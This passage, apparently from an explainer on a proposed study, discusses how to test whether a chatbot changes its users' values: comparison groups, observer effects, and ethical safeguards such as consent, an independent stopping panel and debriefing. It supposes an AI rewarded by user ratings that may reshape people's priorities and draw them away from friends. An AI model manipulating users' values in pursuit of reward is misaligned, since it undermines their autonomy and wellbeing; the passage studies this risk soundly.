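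Asking people about their values can also shift those values. All three groups would answer the same questions, so comparing them would still be fair. But people who had written down their idea of happiness might notice a change sooner than ordinary users would, so the trial could underestimate the effect. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations.

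The trial also raises an ethical problem, because the rating group would use an AI that might be rewarded for changing them. Participants would have to know this before they agreed to take part, and an independent panel should be able to stop the trial if the diaries showed people losing touch with their friends. At the end, the interviewers should show each participant the list they wrote before the trial, explain what the assistant had done, and ask whether they still preferred their new priorities.
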